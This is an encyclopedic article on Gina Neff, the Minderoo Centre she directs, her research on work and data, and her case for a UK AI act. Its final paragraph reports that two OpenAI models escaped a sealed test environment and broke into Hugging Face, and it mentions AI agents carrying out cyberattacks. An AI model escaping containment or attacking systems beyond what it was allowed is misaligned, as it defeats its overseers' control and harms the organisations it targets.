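# Gina Neff, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, and the public debate on AI

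## Gina Neff's career and the centre she directs

Gina Neff is an American sociologist who studies work, data and digital technology. She is Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London and directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (the centre) at the University of Cambridge. The centre is a research group that studies the power of technology companies and advises on how to govern their products. Responsible AI refers to research and practice that aims to make AI systems accountable and beneficial to the people they affect. Neff also helps run the UK's public research programme in that field, and she has urged the UK to pass a general law on AI.

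Neff specialises in the sociology of organisations. She studies how firms and professions arrange work, who makes the decisions and who bears the risks. She usually asks how a new technology affects those arrangements, as she does in her books on internet start-ups, self-tracking and data science.

### Training and posts before Cambridge

Neff took her first degree, in economics and Middle Eastern languages and cultures, at Columbia College in New York in 1993. She then turned to sociology. Magdalene College's *Professor Gina Neff* lists an MPhil from the Graduate Center of the City University of New York and another from Columbia. She completed her doctorate at Columbia in 2004 under David Stark, a sociologist who studies organisations and innovation.

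Her early posts were mostly in the United States. She was an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and an associate professor at the University of Washington, and held appointments at Princeton, Stanford, New York University and the University of California, Los Angeles. She was also an associate professor at Central European University's School of Public Policy, then in Budapest. She then moved to Britain to join the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for the social study of the internet. She became Professor of Technology and Society, a post she held jointly in the institute and Oxford's sociology department.

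At Oxford, Neff led a project comparing how different industries adopt AI, and taught the institute's compulsory course on the social dynamics of the internet. She also led the team behind the A to Z of AI, a free website for beginners that won a Webby, an annual prize for websites, in 2021. According to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Professor Gina Neff*, the site reached over a million people in 17 languages as part of Google's AI skills training. Neff had therefore worked alongside one of the largest technology companies shortly before taking a post in which she would criticise their power.

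She had also worked with her future funder, Minderoo Foundation, the Australian philanthropy that gives the Cambridge centre its name. Neff led *AI @ Work*, a report the foundation released when it set up a grant scheme at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*.

### The appointment of September 2021

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021) announced Neff's move to Cambridge on 23 September 2021. In it, Steven Connor said he expected her to expand the centre's research and its effect on the world. Connor directed CRASSH, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, which housed the new centre. John Naughton, a newspaper columnist and historian of the internet who chaired the advisory board, praised her intellect, vision and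 ability to inspire young researchers. The centre was still small and needed someone to build a team as well as publish.

Neff's own statement was much more combative. She said that over twenty years the big technology businesses had "accumulated power at an unprecedented speed" and had become "a major threat to both our democracies and our planet". She called for reclaiming the internet for civil society, developing alternatives that put everyday technologies under democratic control, and reducing the harm that technology does to the environment. She said democratic values should take precedence over corporate interests.

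Neff gave no evidence for her claims about democracy and the planet, though a short appointment notice would not be expected to include any. Her statement is still a useful record of how she understood the job. In one sentence, she promised to share research and to "campaign for fundamental change globally", an aim that directors of university research centres do not always state so openly.

Before leaving Oxford, Neff held posts there and at Cambridge at the same time. The Women's Forum (2021), an international conference organisation, introduced her for its 2021 meeting as both executive director at Cambridge and a professor at Oxford. Biographies from that autumn therefore correctly list two employers.

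### The centre she took over

Neff directs the centre but did not found it. John Naughton is one of its co-founders, and it grew out of two earlier CRASSH projects, described in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor John Naughton*. Naughton ran a study of conspiracy and democracy with the historian Richard Evans and the political theorist David Runciman from 2013 to 2018. He and Runciman also ran a two-year project on technology and democracy from 2014. Both men then sat on the new centre's advisory board.

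By 13 August 2020, more than a year before Neff's appointment, CRASSH (2020) was already presenting the centre to the public. Its mission was to study what digital technologies mean for constitutional democracy and to give policymakers evidence on which to act. The University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH* describes a five-year programme with five emphases:

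- public ignorance about the effects of technology, including work with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *Observer*, and *The Economist* to improve reporting on it
- the future of work
- the environmental impact of digital technology
- trust and accountability in the technology industry
- creative uses of digital technology that might revive democracy, with European examples from the previous decade.

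The formal launch came only in September 2021, the month of Neff's appointment, which is why some directories give 2021 as the founding year.

By the end of her first months in charge, the five emphases had become four themes. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022*, which covers April 2021 to March 2022, lists them as public understanding of digital technologies, work and its future, environmental impact, and the relationship between technology and trust in society. The search for democratic uses of technology was no longer a separate theme, though the plans for the trust theme included research on alternatives to current digital infrastructure and the ways companies make money from it.

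The team had eight core members that year. Five did research: Neff, the senior research associate Hunter Vaughan, and three research associates, Louise Hickman, Hugo Leal and Julia Rone. The other three handled project administration, communications and Neff's office. The centre had roughly one researcher for each of its four themes, and much of its early output came from workshops, events and partnerships with larger bodies.

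Nine people sat on the advisory board. Besides Naughton, Runciman and Connor, they included the economist Diane Coyle, the journalism scholar Emily Bell, the lawyer and journalist Richard Danbury and the documentary filmmaker Sheila Hayman. The other two had ties to Minderoo. Julia Powles directed a Minderoo-funded technology policy lab at the University of Western Australia, and Sarah Wynn-Williams was chief executive of the foundation's technology arm, Frontier Tech. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *David Runciman* now lists him as a former member. According to the centre's *Emma McDonald*, the foundation is still represented on the board by McDonald, the acting head of its Impact Missions, a set of programmes for urgent problems.

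The themes of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy have changed again under Neff. As of December 2026, its home page groups its projects under three headings: rights, responsibilities and accountability as AI spreads into public life; the effects of new technologies on work, economies and the planet; and the protection of democracy and the rule of law. The vocabulary is closer to a policy institute's than it was in 2021, but the centre's main accusation is still that technology companies' uncontrolled accumulation of power threatens democracy and the natural environment, which is nearly what Neff said when she was appointed.

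On 20 July 2026 the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership announced in *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) that the Minderoo Centre was joining forces with it. The institute is the part of the university that works with companies on sustainability, and the partnership's stated purpose is to help businesses through the transition to AI. A new three-year gift from Minderoo supports the partnership. Business is a notable addition to the centre's audience, since Neff had spoken in 2021 of reclaiming the internet for civil society. It is unclear whether the centre has formally left CRASSH, as it was still giving out a CRASSH email address in November 2026.

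### Minderoo Foundation and its network

Andrew and Nicola Forrest set up the Minderoo Foundation in 2001 as the Australian Children's Trust. Much of its money comes from their holding in Fortescue, the iron ore company Andrew Forrest founded. In 2023 the couple gave it 220 million Fortescue shares worth nearly A$5 billion, which took its endowment to about A$7.6 billion, according to the foundation's *Andrew and Nicola Forrest donate one-fifth of Fortescue shareholding to philanthropy*. Technology is a small part of what it does. The foundation's *Our purpose* lists its three focus areas as communities, gender equality and natural ecosystems, and places its work on AI among the Impact Missions.

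The Cambridge centre began as part of Minderoo's Tech Impact Network. Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'* reports initial grants of A$20 million for five centres, at Cambridge, Oxford, the University of Western Australia, New York University and the University of California, Los Angeles. The network was to spend five years on what the foundation called tackling lawlessness, empowering workers and reimagining technology. Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, said that research on the ethics of AI suffered from "a massive problem of industry capture", meaning that companies had too much influence over the people who studied them. Minderoo therefore wanted to support critics who had stayed outside that influence.

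CRASSH and Forrest both described Cambridge as the network's first node. But the University of Western Australia said in *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020) that its own lab, under Powles, would coordinate and lead the global project, with Cambridge and the others as companion programmes.

The foundation has since adopted an Australia-first approach with fewer causes. In April 2024 it cut about 100 jobs and consolidated several of its international offices. The Forrests stepped down as co-chairs later that year but kept their seats on the board. The foundation made its 2026 gift to Cambridge after these changes, so the centre has continued even though the foundation has withdrawn from much of its work abroad.

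### Later and parallel posts

Neff has steadily added posts since 2021 while remaining the centre's director, and her many online biographies describe her career at different points in that period. The dates below come mainly from Magdalene College and dated notices. The last column compares them with the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's 2026 profile of her.

| Post | Dates | In the 2026 profile |
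|---|---|---|
| Executive director, the centre | From September 2021 | Yes |
| Associate director, Digital Good Network | 2022–2027 | Yes |
| Senior role at Responsible AI UK, now deputy chief executive | 2023–2028 | Yes |
| Senior research fellow, Magdalene College, Cambridge | Elected October 2023 | No |
| Professor of Responsible AI, Queen Mary | By September 2024 | Yes |
| Board, Social Science Research Council (US) | From 2022 | Yes |
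| Boards, Institute for the Future of Work and Reset.tech | By September 2024 | Yes |
| Strategic Advisory Network, Economic and Social Research Council (UK) | From 2021 | No |
| Chair of the board, Bright, a social media start-up | By 2021, until at least October 2023 | No |

Short profiles leave things out, so a gap in the last column does not prove that Neff gave up a post. The fellowship at Magdalene is the most likely omission. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Gina Neff elected Senior Research Fellow at Magdalene College, Cambridge* (2023) records her election, and the college still has a page for her. It is less clear whether she is still involved with Bright, which appears in her biographies from 2021 and 2023 but not in the later ones.

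Neff was probably appointed to her chair at Queen Mary University of London in 2024, though the date is harder to establish than those of her other posts. The university's announcement, *Digital Environment Research Institute welcomes two new professors*, is undated but was online by September 2024. Earlier that year, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's biography of her, *Gina Neff*, did not mention Queen Mary. Neff called the university "an ideal place to anchor research on the impact of AI on people's lives", and named responsible technology in communities and the rapid change in jobs as her other interests there.

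Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) links research groups, companies and public bodies that work on responsible AI. It is funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. Neff's title there has changed at least twice. She started as head of strategy, was later listed as chair of the strategy group with a seat on the executive leadership team, and was deputy chief executive by the time of the Queen Mary announcement. RAi UK's *Professor Gina Neff* also lists her as deputy chief executive.

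The smaller Digital Good Network studies what a good digital society would consist of and how to bring one about. It is funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds British social science. Neff's title is co-director in some biographies and associate director in others, including the network entry on her Magdalene page and the 2026 profile.

Magdalene College also lists the share of Neff's working time assigned to each grant: 0.4 of a full-time post for RAi UK, 0.15 for the Digital Good Network and 0.1 for AI4Trust, a European project from 2023 to 2026 to build an early-warning dashboard for misinformation. These total 0.65, not counting her work for the centre. The figures predate her Queen Mary chair and may have changed, but they suggest that she has run the centre as one of several jobs, and that a good part of her influence on British AI research has come through bodies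 that Minderoo does not fund.

In September 2026, RAi UK and the page *Prof Gina Neff* from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy both listed Neff as a professor at Queen Mary, executive director of the Minderoo Centre, deputy chief executive of RAi UK and associate director of the Digital Good Network. The Bennett School adds that she leads Cambridge's Humanitarian Action Programme and advises UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy.

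## Her research on work and data

In her studies of start-ups, step counters, hospitals and building sites, Neff looks for the people who do the extra work that makes a new technology useful. Most of her research is qualitative, so it is better at showing how people adapt to a technology than at counting how many gain or lose from it.

### Venture Labor

In *Venture Labor* (2012), Neff used interviews and fieldwork to study people who worked for internet companies in New York's "Silicon Alley" in the 1990s. Some had moved to be near a booming industry that soon collapsed, and had given up stable hours for the chance to do creative work. Though they were employees, they put their own time, energy and other resources into their employers' businesses, much as a founder would. Neff called this investment venture labour and wanted to know why they made it.

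The term echoes venture capital, but a venture capitalist backs many risky companies so that one success can pay for the failures, while most employees can work for only one firm at a time. If that firm closes, they lose their job and whatever extra effort they put into it.

Neff began from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Nobody in Silicon Alley could know which firms would survive, but workers came to see that uncertainty as risks they were each responsible for managing. Neff argues that this happened because economic risk had been moving from institutions to individuals across American society. The chance of a reward had replaced loyalty between firms and their staff, and the dot-com boom made taking risks look glamorous. In a talk published by Microsoft, *How Entrepreneurs Came to Own Innovation*,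 she argued that high-tech industries would have to understand this shift if they wanted "sustainable work environments".

The book won a 2013 award from the American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies. Some online accounts attribute that award to *Self-Tracking*, which did not appear until 2016.

In 2017 Neff co-edited a forum on venture labour in the *International Journal of Communication*. One response, *How Venture Labor Sheds Light on the Digital Platform Economy*, applied the idea to people who do deskilled work for online platforms for little or no pay. It argued that venture labourers and platform workers both accept poor terms because they come to see the work as serving their own goals, while the value they create goes elsewhere. This sympathetic extension of Neff's argument also raises a difficulty. Silicon Alley's employees had interesting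 work and some hope of getting rich, but many platform workers have neither, so a theory of why people embrace risk may explain less about them than a lack of better jobs does.

### Self-Tracking

In *Self-Tracking* (2016), Neff and Dawn Nafus, then an anthropologist at the chipmaker Intel, examined what people do with records of their own sleep, steps, meals and medication. The book covers commercial devices, doctors, and the Quantified Self, a network of enthusiasts who meet to compare the results of experiments on themselves. In a typical experiment, a person changes a habit and checks whether the numbers change too.

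In an interview, *Exploring the world of self-tracking* (Neff and Sutcliffe, 2017), Neff disagreed with critics who had described self-tracking enthusiasts as infatuated with technology. At the meetups, she had seen people trying to work out what their numbers meant and whether they were normal. A heart rate or a step count meant little to someone looking at it alone, so they did this largely by showing their results to one another.

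Device makers also wanted the data. Neff said that customers assumed the records were theirs, but companies too often acted as the sole owners. She favoured the anthropologist Bill Maurer's proposal to replace data ownership with data "kinship", under which companies and customers would both have rights and responsibilities over data they produce together. In practice, customers would need to be able to extract their records, query them and combine them with other data. Nafus had led the development of Data Sense, a tool that let people without statistical training do some of this.

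Neff was sceptical about the medical benefits. She cited clinical trial data showing that activity trackers did not help people lose weight, and said that most wearables and apps fell out of use after six months. Doctors in the study said they needed more resources, not more data. Researchers were learning to detect mood disorders from data on people's phones, which the law protected less strictly than medical records. As in *Venture Labor*, individuals were taking on work that institutions had left undone. Here they were filling gaps in health care, with few safeguards if an insurer used the results against them.

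A 2017 review on the sociology site The Society Pages judged the book most useful as an introduction to self-tracking and its cultural setting, and said much the same of Deborah Lupton's *The Quantified Self*. That is fair for a short book in the Essential Knowledge series. Neff and Nafus give the technology industry and medicine one chapter each, which is enough to describe the conflict over data but not to measure who profits from it.

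### Data work

*Human-Centered Data Science* (2022), a textbook Neff wrote with Cecilia Aragon, Shion Guha, Marina Kogan and Michael Muller, teaches students to notice the human choices at each stage of a data project. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted. Someone has to define a readmission, decide what to do with incomplete records, choose which past patients the model will learn from, and set an acceptable number of wrong predictions. Someone else has to explain the result to the ward. Each choice can change which patients get attention, even if the mathematics is correct.

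Neff had been studying such choices at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI & Data Diversity* describes a project that Microsoft funded from August 2019 to January 2021. The researchers began with what they called an "enormous implementation problem": the difficulty of turning an analysis into decisions that people can accept. They asked how a team's mix of gender, ethnicity and academic discipline affects this process, how office routines and human biases shape the use of data, and what an organisation needs before its data scientists can act on their ethical concerns.

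The British Academy funded a second project in 2019–20, giving Neff time to write a book about the construction industry, where she had done more than a decade of qualitative research. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Data Work*, she found that front-line workers fitted new kinds of data into their existing social structures, although the usual expectation was that the data would replace those structures. The biography in ACM CSCW's *Keynotes* (2025) lists her three MIT Press books but no book about construction.

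For *AI @ Work* (2020), Neff and two doctoral students, Nayana Prakash and Maggie McGrath, analysed over 400 English-language news articles from 2019 and 2020 about AI in workplaces. They set aside stories that read like company press releases and sorted the problems in the rest into three groups:

- **Integration:** a system that worked in training fails in a messier workplace. Some medical systems rejected images taken under normal clinical conditions.
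- **Reliance:** an organisation trusts its AI system too much or too little.
- **Transparency:** customers cannot see where the work happens or who does it. Some companies sold services as automated when people overseas were doing the work.

The authors concluded that AI systems in workplaces were "frequently ineffective, simplistic and opaque". News stories cannot show how frequent these problems are, because reporters have little reason to write about software that works. The stories are better evidence of how these systems fail. They also predate today's AI models, so the technical failures may be less common now.

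Neff gave a fuller account of the people behind such systems in a talk on 23 November 2020. In its announcement, *Data work* (2020), the Oxford Martin School promised a framework for predicting where differences between a system's design and its use would cause dangerous oversights. In the talk, Neff defined data work as interpreting data in context, making its use fair and inclusive, and talking to the people it affects. Her main example came from research with Danish and American colleagues on hospital staff in Denmark and the United States.

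American hospitals attach a billing code to each procedure. Analysts reuse these billing records for data science, combining the codes to see how long patients stay and which treatments lead to which outcomes. The codes are useful only if they are right, so specialist staff make sure that each procedure has the correct one. In Denmark, medical secretaries do comparable work when they transcribe records and make them meaningful to others. The same employees deal with people who think a code about them is wrong or who worry about their privacy.

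This gives the hospital a new source of analysis and its data scientists records they can use. The clerical staff get more responsibility, since an error they miss can carry over into every later study. Neff argued that organisations had not recognised how much the data revolution depended on such people. The case supports her claim that automated systems need human work, but it is less clear whether the staff received anything in return, such as better pay or a say in how the hospital used the data.

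### AI and women's working lives

Clerical work is also central to *The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women* (2022), a report Neff wrote with Clementine Collett of Oxford and Livia Gouvea Gomes of the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank, which lends to countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, published the report jointly with UNESCO and the OECD on 8 March that year. Neff and her co-authors reviewed existing research and added case studies, including one on farming in Africa and another on digital training in Latin America.

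In *The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women*, Collett, Neff and Gouvea Gomes (2022) found no clear answer to whether AI would automate more of women's jobs or men's. Some studies put men at greater risk because women more often do care work and other jobs that depend on personal contact. Others put women at greater risk because so many of them do routine office work. In the United States, women made up 70% of clerical and administrative staff, and one estimate put the automation potential of those jobs at 60%. The gap between women and men also varied by country. In Bolivia, 30% of women and 10% of men were in jobs at high risk of automation, while in El Salvador the shares were 29% and 31%.

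The evidence on hiring was also incomplete. In one experiment, researchers set the gender on a user's profile to female and saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. They could not tell whether the advertiser, the platform or something else was responsible, because the companies did not disclose how their systems placed advertisements. Collett and colleagues called for more transparency and research.

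A useful farming tool can still widen the gap between men and women. In Rwanda, a platform called Buy from Women maps farmers' plots, forecasts their yields and gives them market prices, which can help them avoid selling too cheaply. But Haroon Akram-Lodhi, a professor at Trent University in Canada, said that men usually have more money to spend on new technology and might take over its benefits on farms that couples run together.

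The report's recommendations are broader than its evidence. It advises governments and companies to train more women in digital skills, involve more of them in designing AI, allow for differences between countries, work with affected groups and avoid building gender stereotypes into products. It makes governments, employers, unions and universities responsible for closing the skills gap, so that women do not have to manage the risk alone, as Silicon Alley's workers did.

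Collett and colleagues acknowledged that most of their research came from richer countries and from corporate or professional workplaces. The report's age is now a bigger limitation, because it came out eight months before ChatGPT. It listed creative work, planning and decision-making among the areas where people still outperformed machines. It also cited OECD research that found an overall fall in employment unlikely in occupations exposed to AI. Both judgements need checking against later evidence.

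### The 2025 keynote

Neff returned to construction on 22 October 2025 in her closing keynote in Bergen, Norway, at CSCW, an academic conference on how people work together using computers. In the talk, "Negotiating Innovation", she used the building industry's move to digital tools to consider how AI might change other jobs.

Audience posts collected by Lightnews (2025) outline what Neff said. She described automation as a myth if it means a machine arrives and replaces what was there. One listener recorded her summary as "Innovation isn't disruption, it's negotiation." In her account, a new system first exposes the existing sociotechnical arrangements, meaning the people, rules and organisations that make a technology work. Employees then work out over time what the system will do and how their jobs will change.

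On this basis, she advised employers to rethink how they structure teams and to give those teams time and space to find out what works. She asked the researchers in the audience to recognise the work of negotiating innovation, prepare people for increased capacity, map the constraints institutions impose, and help create social structures that bring people together.

Construction is a good industry for observing this because a building project involves many firms and trades that have to agree before anything changes. It may therefore be a poor guide to office work that one person does alone on a computer, where an employer can introduce an AI system without consulting anyone else.

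### Evidence from 2026

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are a much harder test of Neff's argument than the faulty systems of 2020 were.

Some of the evidence supports her. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly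 seven hours a week. About 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and the researchers concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages such as testing and checking. In all three cases, people were still interpreting and repairing the output, as the hospital coders did.

The employment figures are harder to reconcile with her account. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The researchers named AI only as a possible cause, so the figures do not prove that it is replacing office workers, but they do make the OECD's earlier reassurance less convincing. If AI is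 reducing clerical hiring in particular, women will probably bear more of the loss because they hold most of those jobs.

The same researchers attributed the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs. This is a problem for Neff's argument, because negotiation at work includes only those who already have a job there. A team may spend months working out a sensible way to divide work with its new AI system while its manager decides not to fill the next vacancy. The person who would have got that job has no part in the negotiation, and a sociologist who studies the team will not meet them.

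## Her case for regulating AI and the replies to it

Neff wants Parliament to pass an AI act, a general law like the EU's, to protect workers, consumers and other citizens. She gave her reasons on 13 June 2025 in *Does the UK need an AI Act?*, a feature in the British political magazine *New Statesman* that put the question to six specialists. The specialists were not replying to one another, and some of them agree with Neff more than the headlines over their pieces suggest.

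### One law or 90 regulators

Neff began with the UK's sector-specific approach to regulating AI, under which Conservative governments had left the job to about 90 existing regulators, each working within its own field. She wrote that this was only ever a stopgap while ministers waited to see what else was needed. Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan, launched in January 2025, supported the AI industry but in her view did too little to help workers and communities adapt. She thought further delay would confuse businesses and leave people unsure of their rights.

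Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, defended the sector-specific approach. He called general legislation "a blunt tool" that could burden safe and useful systems along with dangerous ones. He would rather give existing regulators more money, expertise and legal powers, beyond the £10 million the government had already allocated. He is persuasive about the difficulty of drafting, because a rule that covers both a hospital scanner and a bank's fraud detector has to be so general that specialists in each field will end up interpreting it anyway. Neff does not say which duties would apply to every AI system, or whether a new body would enforce them.

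Like Mökander, she wants regulators to have stronger enforcement tools, so they disagree mainly about harms that occur in many fields at once. Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, two Oxford researchers who also contributed to the feature, gave bias, privacy and environmental damage as examples. They added that there were too few AI experts for every regulator to have enough. The extra money Mökander proposes would help with the shortage, but 90 well-staffed regulators could still disagree about what counts as a biased system.

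Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights, wanted regulation but thought an AI act should govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She saw enormous benefit from AI in health but thought the claims made for it in education far exceeded what it delivered. Her approach could make Neff's act workable by combining a few common duties with detailed rules for each use.

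Regulating how AI is used does less about faults in a model that affect every product built on it. Ritchie makes this case in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* by comparing AI to cars, where the law covers both how people drive and whether the car has seatbelts. If the government wants models to resist users who try to talk them out of their safeguards, it can require this of the few companies that develop the models, or of the thousands of businesses that use them and cannot fix the problem.

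### Who answers for a failure

Neff asked who is liable when an AI system fails or discriminates, or when someone turns it into a weapon. She said an AI act should answer these questions, but did not answer them herself. They are difficult because one product may involve a developer that trained the model, a software company that adapted it and an organisation that used it on the public. Accountability requires at least one of them to explain a decision, take responsibility for the harm and provide a remedy.

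Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, wrote that UK regulation tends to cover only the organisations using AI, which gives developers little reason to deal with harms they are best placed to prevent. He would judge a bill by whether it helped the government tackle everyday problems such as bias and fraud at their source. He improves on Neff's account by naming a responsible party, the developer, but does not settle how much of the blame should stay with the user, who may have ignored the developer's instructions.

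### An illustrative case: a job applicant rejected by software

A woman might apply for a job with a chain of shops that has bought software to score applications. The chain automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, so it could turn her down without anyone reading her form.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* became law six days after Neff's essay appeared and replaced the UK's rules on automated decisions. The old rules largely prohibited companies from making important decisions about job applicants by software alone, with exceptions such as the applicant's explicit consent. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's report on recruitment. Neff had asked for clearer rules on automated decisions and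 better recourse against them. Parliament kept some recourse but gave employers more freedom to automate.

The applicant first has to show that the new rules cover her. Under *Data protection and privacy*, the relevant part of the act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, and significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious one. Losing the chance of a job would very probably qualify as significant. The chain could not avoid the rules by having a manager approve the software's list without reading it. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) explains that a process can count as solely automated even if a person takes some part in it.

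If the rules do apply, the chain must tell her about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it, and have a person intervene. Stricter rules apply if the software used specially protected information, such as data about her health or ethnicity. The ICO can fine a company that ignores these duties. She could also bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010 if the software put her at a disadvantage because of her sex or race, though the chain and its supplier would hold most of the evidence.

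These rights do little for someone who does not know that software rejected her. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that many did not realise their hiring tools triggered legal duties, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO asked businesses to review their use of automated hiring decisions. It published draft guidance at the same time, with a final version due later in the year and a statutory code of practice to follow.

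Neff's proposals would help most with this problem. A transparency requirement could oblige the chain to disclose that it used software and what the software measured. An accountability provision could settle whether the chain or its supplier is responsible for a faulty score, and stronger enforcement could make employers check the software they buy. But the applicant already has a right to human intervention, so the value of any further recourse would depend on whether she would get the reasons for her own score, whether the reviewer would have to reconsider her from the beginning, and whether she could claim money from the supplier, none of which Neff specifies.

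The case partly supports Mökander, since an existing regulator investigated hiring and drafted guidance without an AI act. But it also shows a risk in his approach, because employers had been using the software without knowing which rules applied to it. Birtwistle's proposal would add the most here, because a supplier may sell the same scoring system to hundreds of employers, and correcting it once would help applicants who never complain.

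### Copyright, corporate power and the environment

Neff also asked for safeguards for intellectual property. Ministers could reply that British copyright law is already strict, since a developer training a model in the UK must use material it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, as lawyers explained to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. But when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. British artists therefore have the least protection against models trained abroad, and Neff does not say whether her act would cover those models.

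The power of technology companies is an older concern of Neff's. In a talk at a Cambridge policy conference, described in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Disruption* (2024), she pointed out that access to AI markets was unequal and said that governments could not leave the market to itself. She called for "institutional restitching", meaning preparing jobs, public services and even families for the disruption AI would bring. In the New Statesman she wrote that the largest companies had cornered global markets and were evading their responsibilities. She called for stronger enforcement but proposed no specific measure to increase competition. Kidron was more concrete, asking why the government did not simply subject AI companies to existing kinds of law on corporate liability, product safety, consumer rights and monopolies.

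Neff also named worries about entry-level jobs, children, inequality and the environment, but the provisions she proposed do not deal directly with any of them. She has elsewhere criticised technology companies for encouraging governments to see AI as a way to speed up the move to green energy "despite the rapacious energy demands of AI". She told the University of Cambridge that such claims appeal to governments counting on AI for economic growth. Some technology leaders argue that AI's contributions to energy research and climate modelling will make up for the power it uses. An AI act could help to test that claim by requiring companies to publish their data centres' energy use, but Neff's essay did not propose this.

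### Regulation and innovation

Neff accused Keir Starmer's government of borrowing the Silicon Valley idea that regulation is the opposite of innovation. She argued that clear rules could make innovation more useful to the public, because people would know who was responsible when something went wrong. Clement-Jones (2025), who sits in the House of Lords and co-founded Parliament's cross-party group on AI, took the same side in *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*.

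Even Mökander's institute partly agrees. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) said that well-designed regulation could speed up the adoption of AI by increasing public trust and encouraging investment. Birtwistle cited the government's market research, which found that the lack of rules was making businesses less confident about using AI. Jirotka and Grieman thought companies might avoid a small market with unclear rules, though they noted that the EU was already discussing whether to simplify its new law for smaller businesses. These arguments make it plausible that some regulation would help, but none of the contributors measured whether the duties Neff wanted would attract more investment than they drove away.

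The government's plan for AI Growth Labs was another attempt to combine the two. According to Whittaker's *UK AI regulation*, the labs would switch off or adjust individual rules for a limited time so that companies could test products in a controlled setting. Responsible AI UK (2026), the research programme Neff helps to run, welcomed the effort to balance innovation with safeguards. Its response summarised its researchers' views and was not her personal statement. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the labs could suspend safety duties, and why ministers were so reluctant to introduce a proper AI bill. The minister promised to protect safety and fundamental rights, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*. The labs that opened in June, starting with legal services, were advisory and helped companies understand the existing rules.

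### From Bletchley to the incidents of 2026

Neff was discussing these questions in public well before she wrote the essay. On 11 May 2023 she spoke to BBC News about whether self-regulation by AI companies was ending, according to the centre's *What guardrails are needed for AI?* (2023). That autumn Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable models of the time.

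In a radio interview with Andrew Marr, Neff complained that the summit had left out what most people cared about. According to the summary in the centre's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), she wanted governments to look at how AI was already affecting information, jobs and communities, and to help people build digital skills. She was criticising the summit's priorities, which does not imply that she thought frontier risks were imaginary. In April 2024 she joined the Crossing Channels podcast for *Can governments regulate AI without stifling innovation?*, an episode whose topics included whether rival nations could cooperate to slow dangerous developments.

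Chatbots soon gave a clear example of a present harm. In November 2025 the BBC interviewed Megan Garcia, an American who had sued Character.ai over the death of her 14-year-old son. She said one of the company's chatbots had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In February 2026 the British government said it would close a "legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Mökander could point out that ministers were able to do this by extending an existing law. Neff could reply that chatbots had reached millions of children before anyone closed the loophole.

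In an April 2026 podcast about work, *In Conversation With… Professor Gina Neff*, with Lucy Lewis, Neff urged employers to let front-line staff decide how to use AI and to stop treating it as a way to cut costs. No 2026 statement by Neff on the risks of frontier models was found.

Those risks became less hypothetical during the year. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Riemer and Peter (2026) in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. By October, Breese was reporting cyberattacks by AI agents on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

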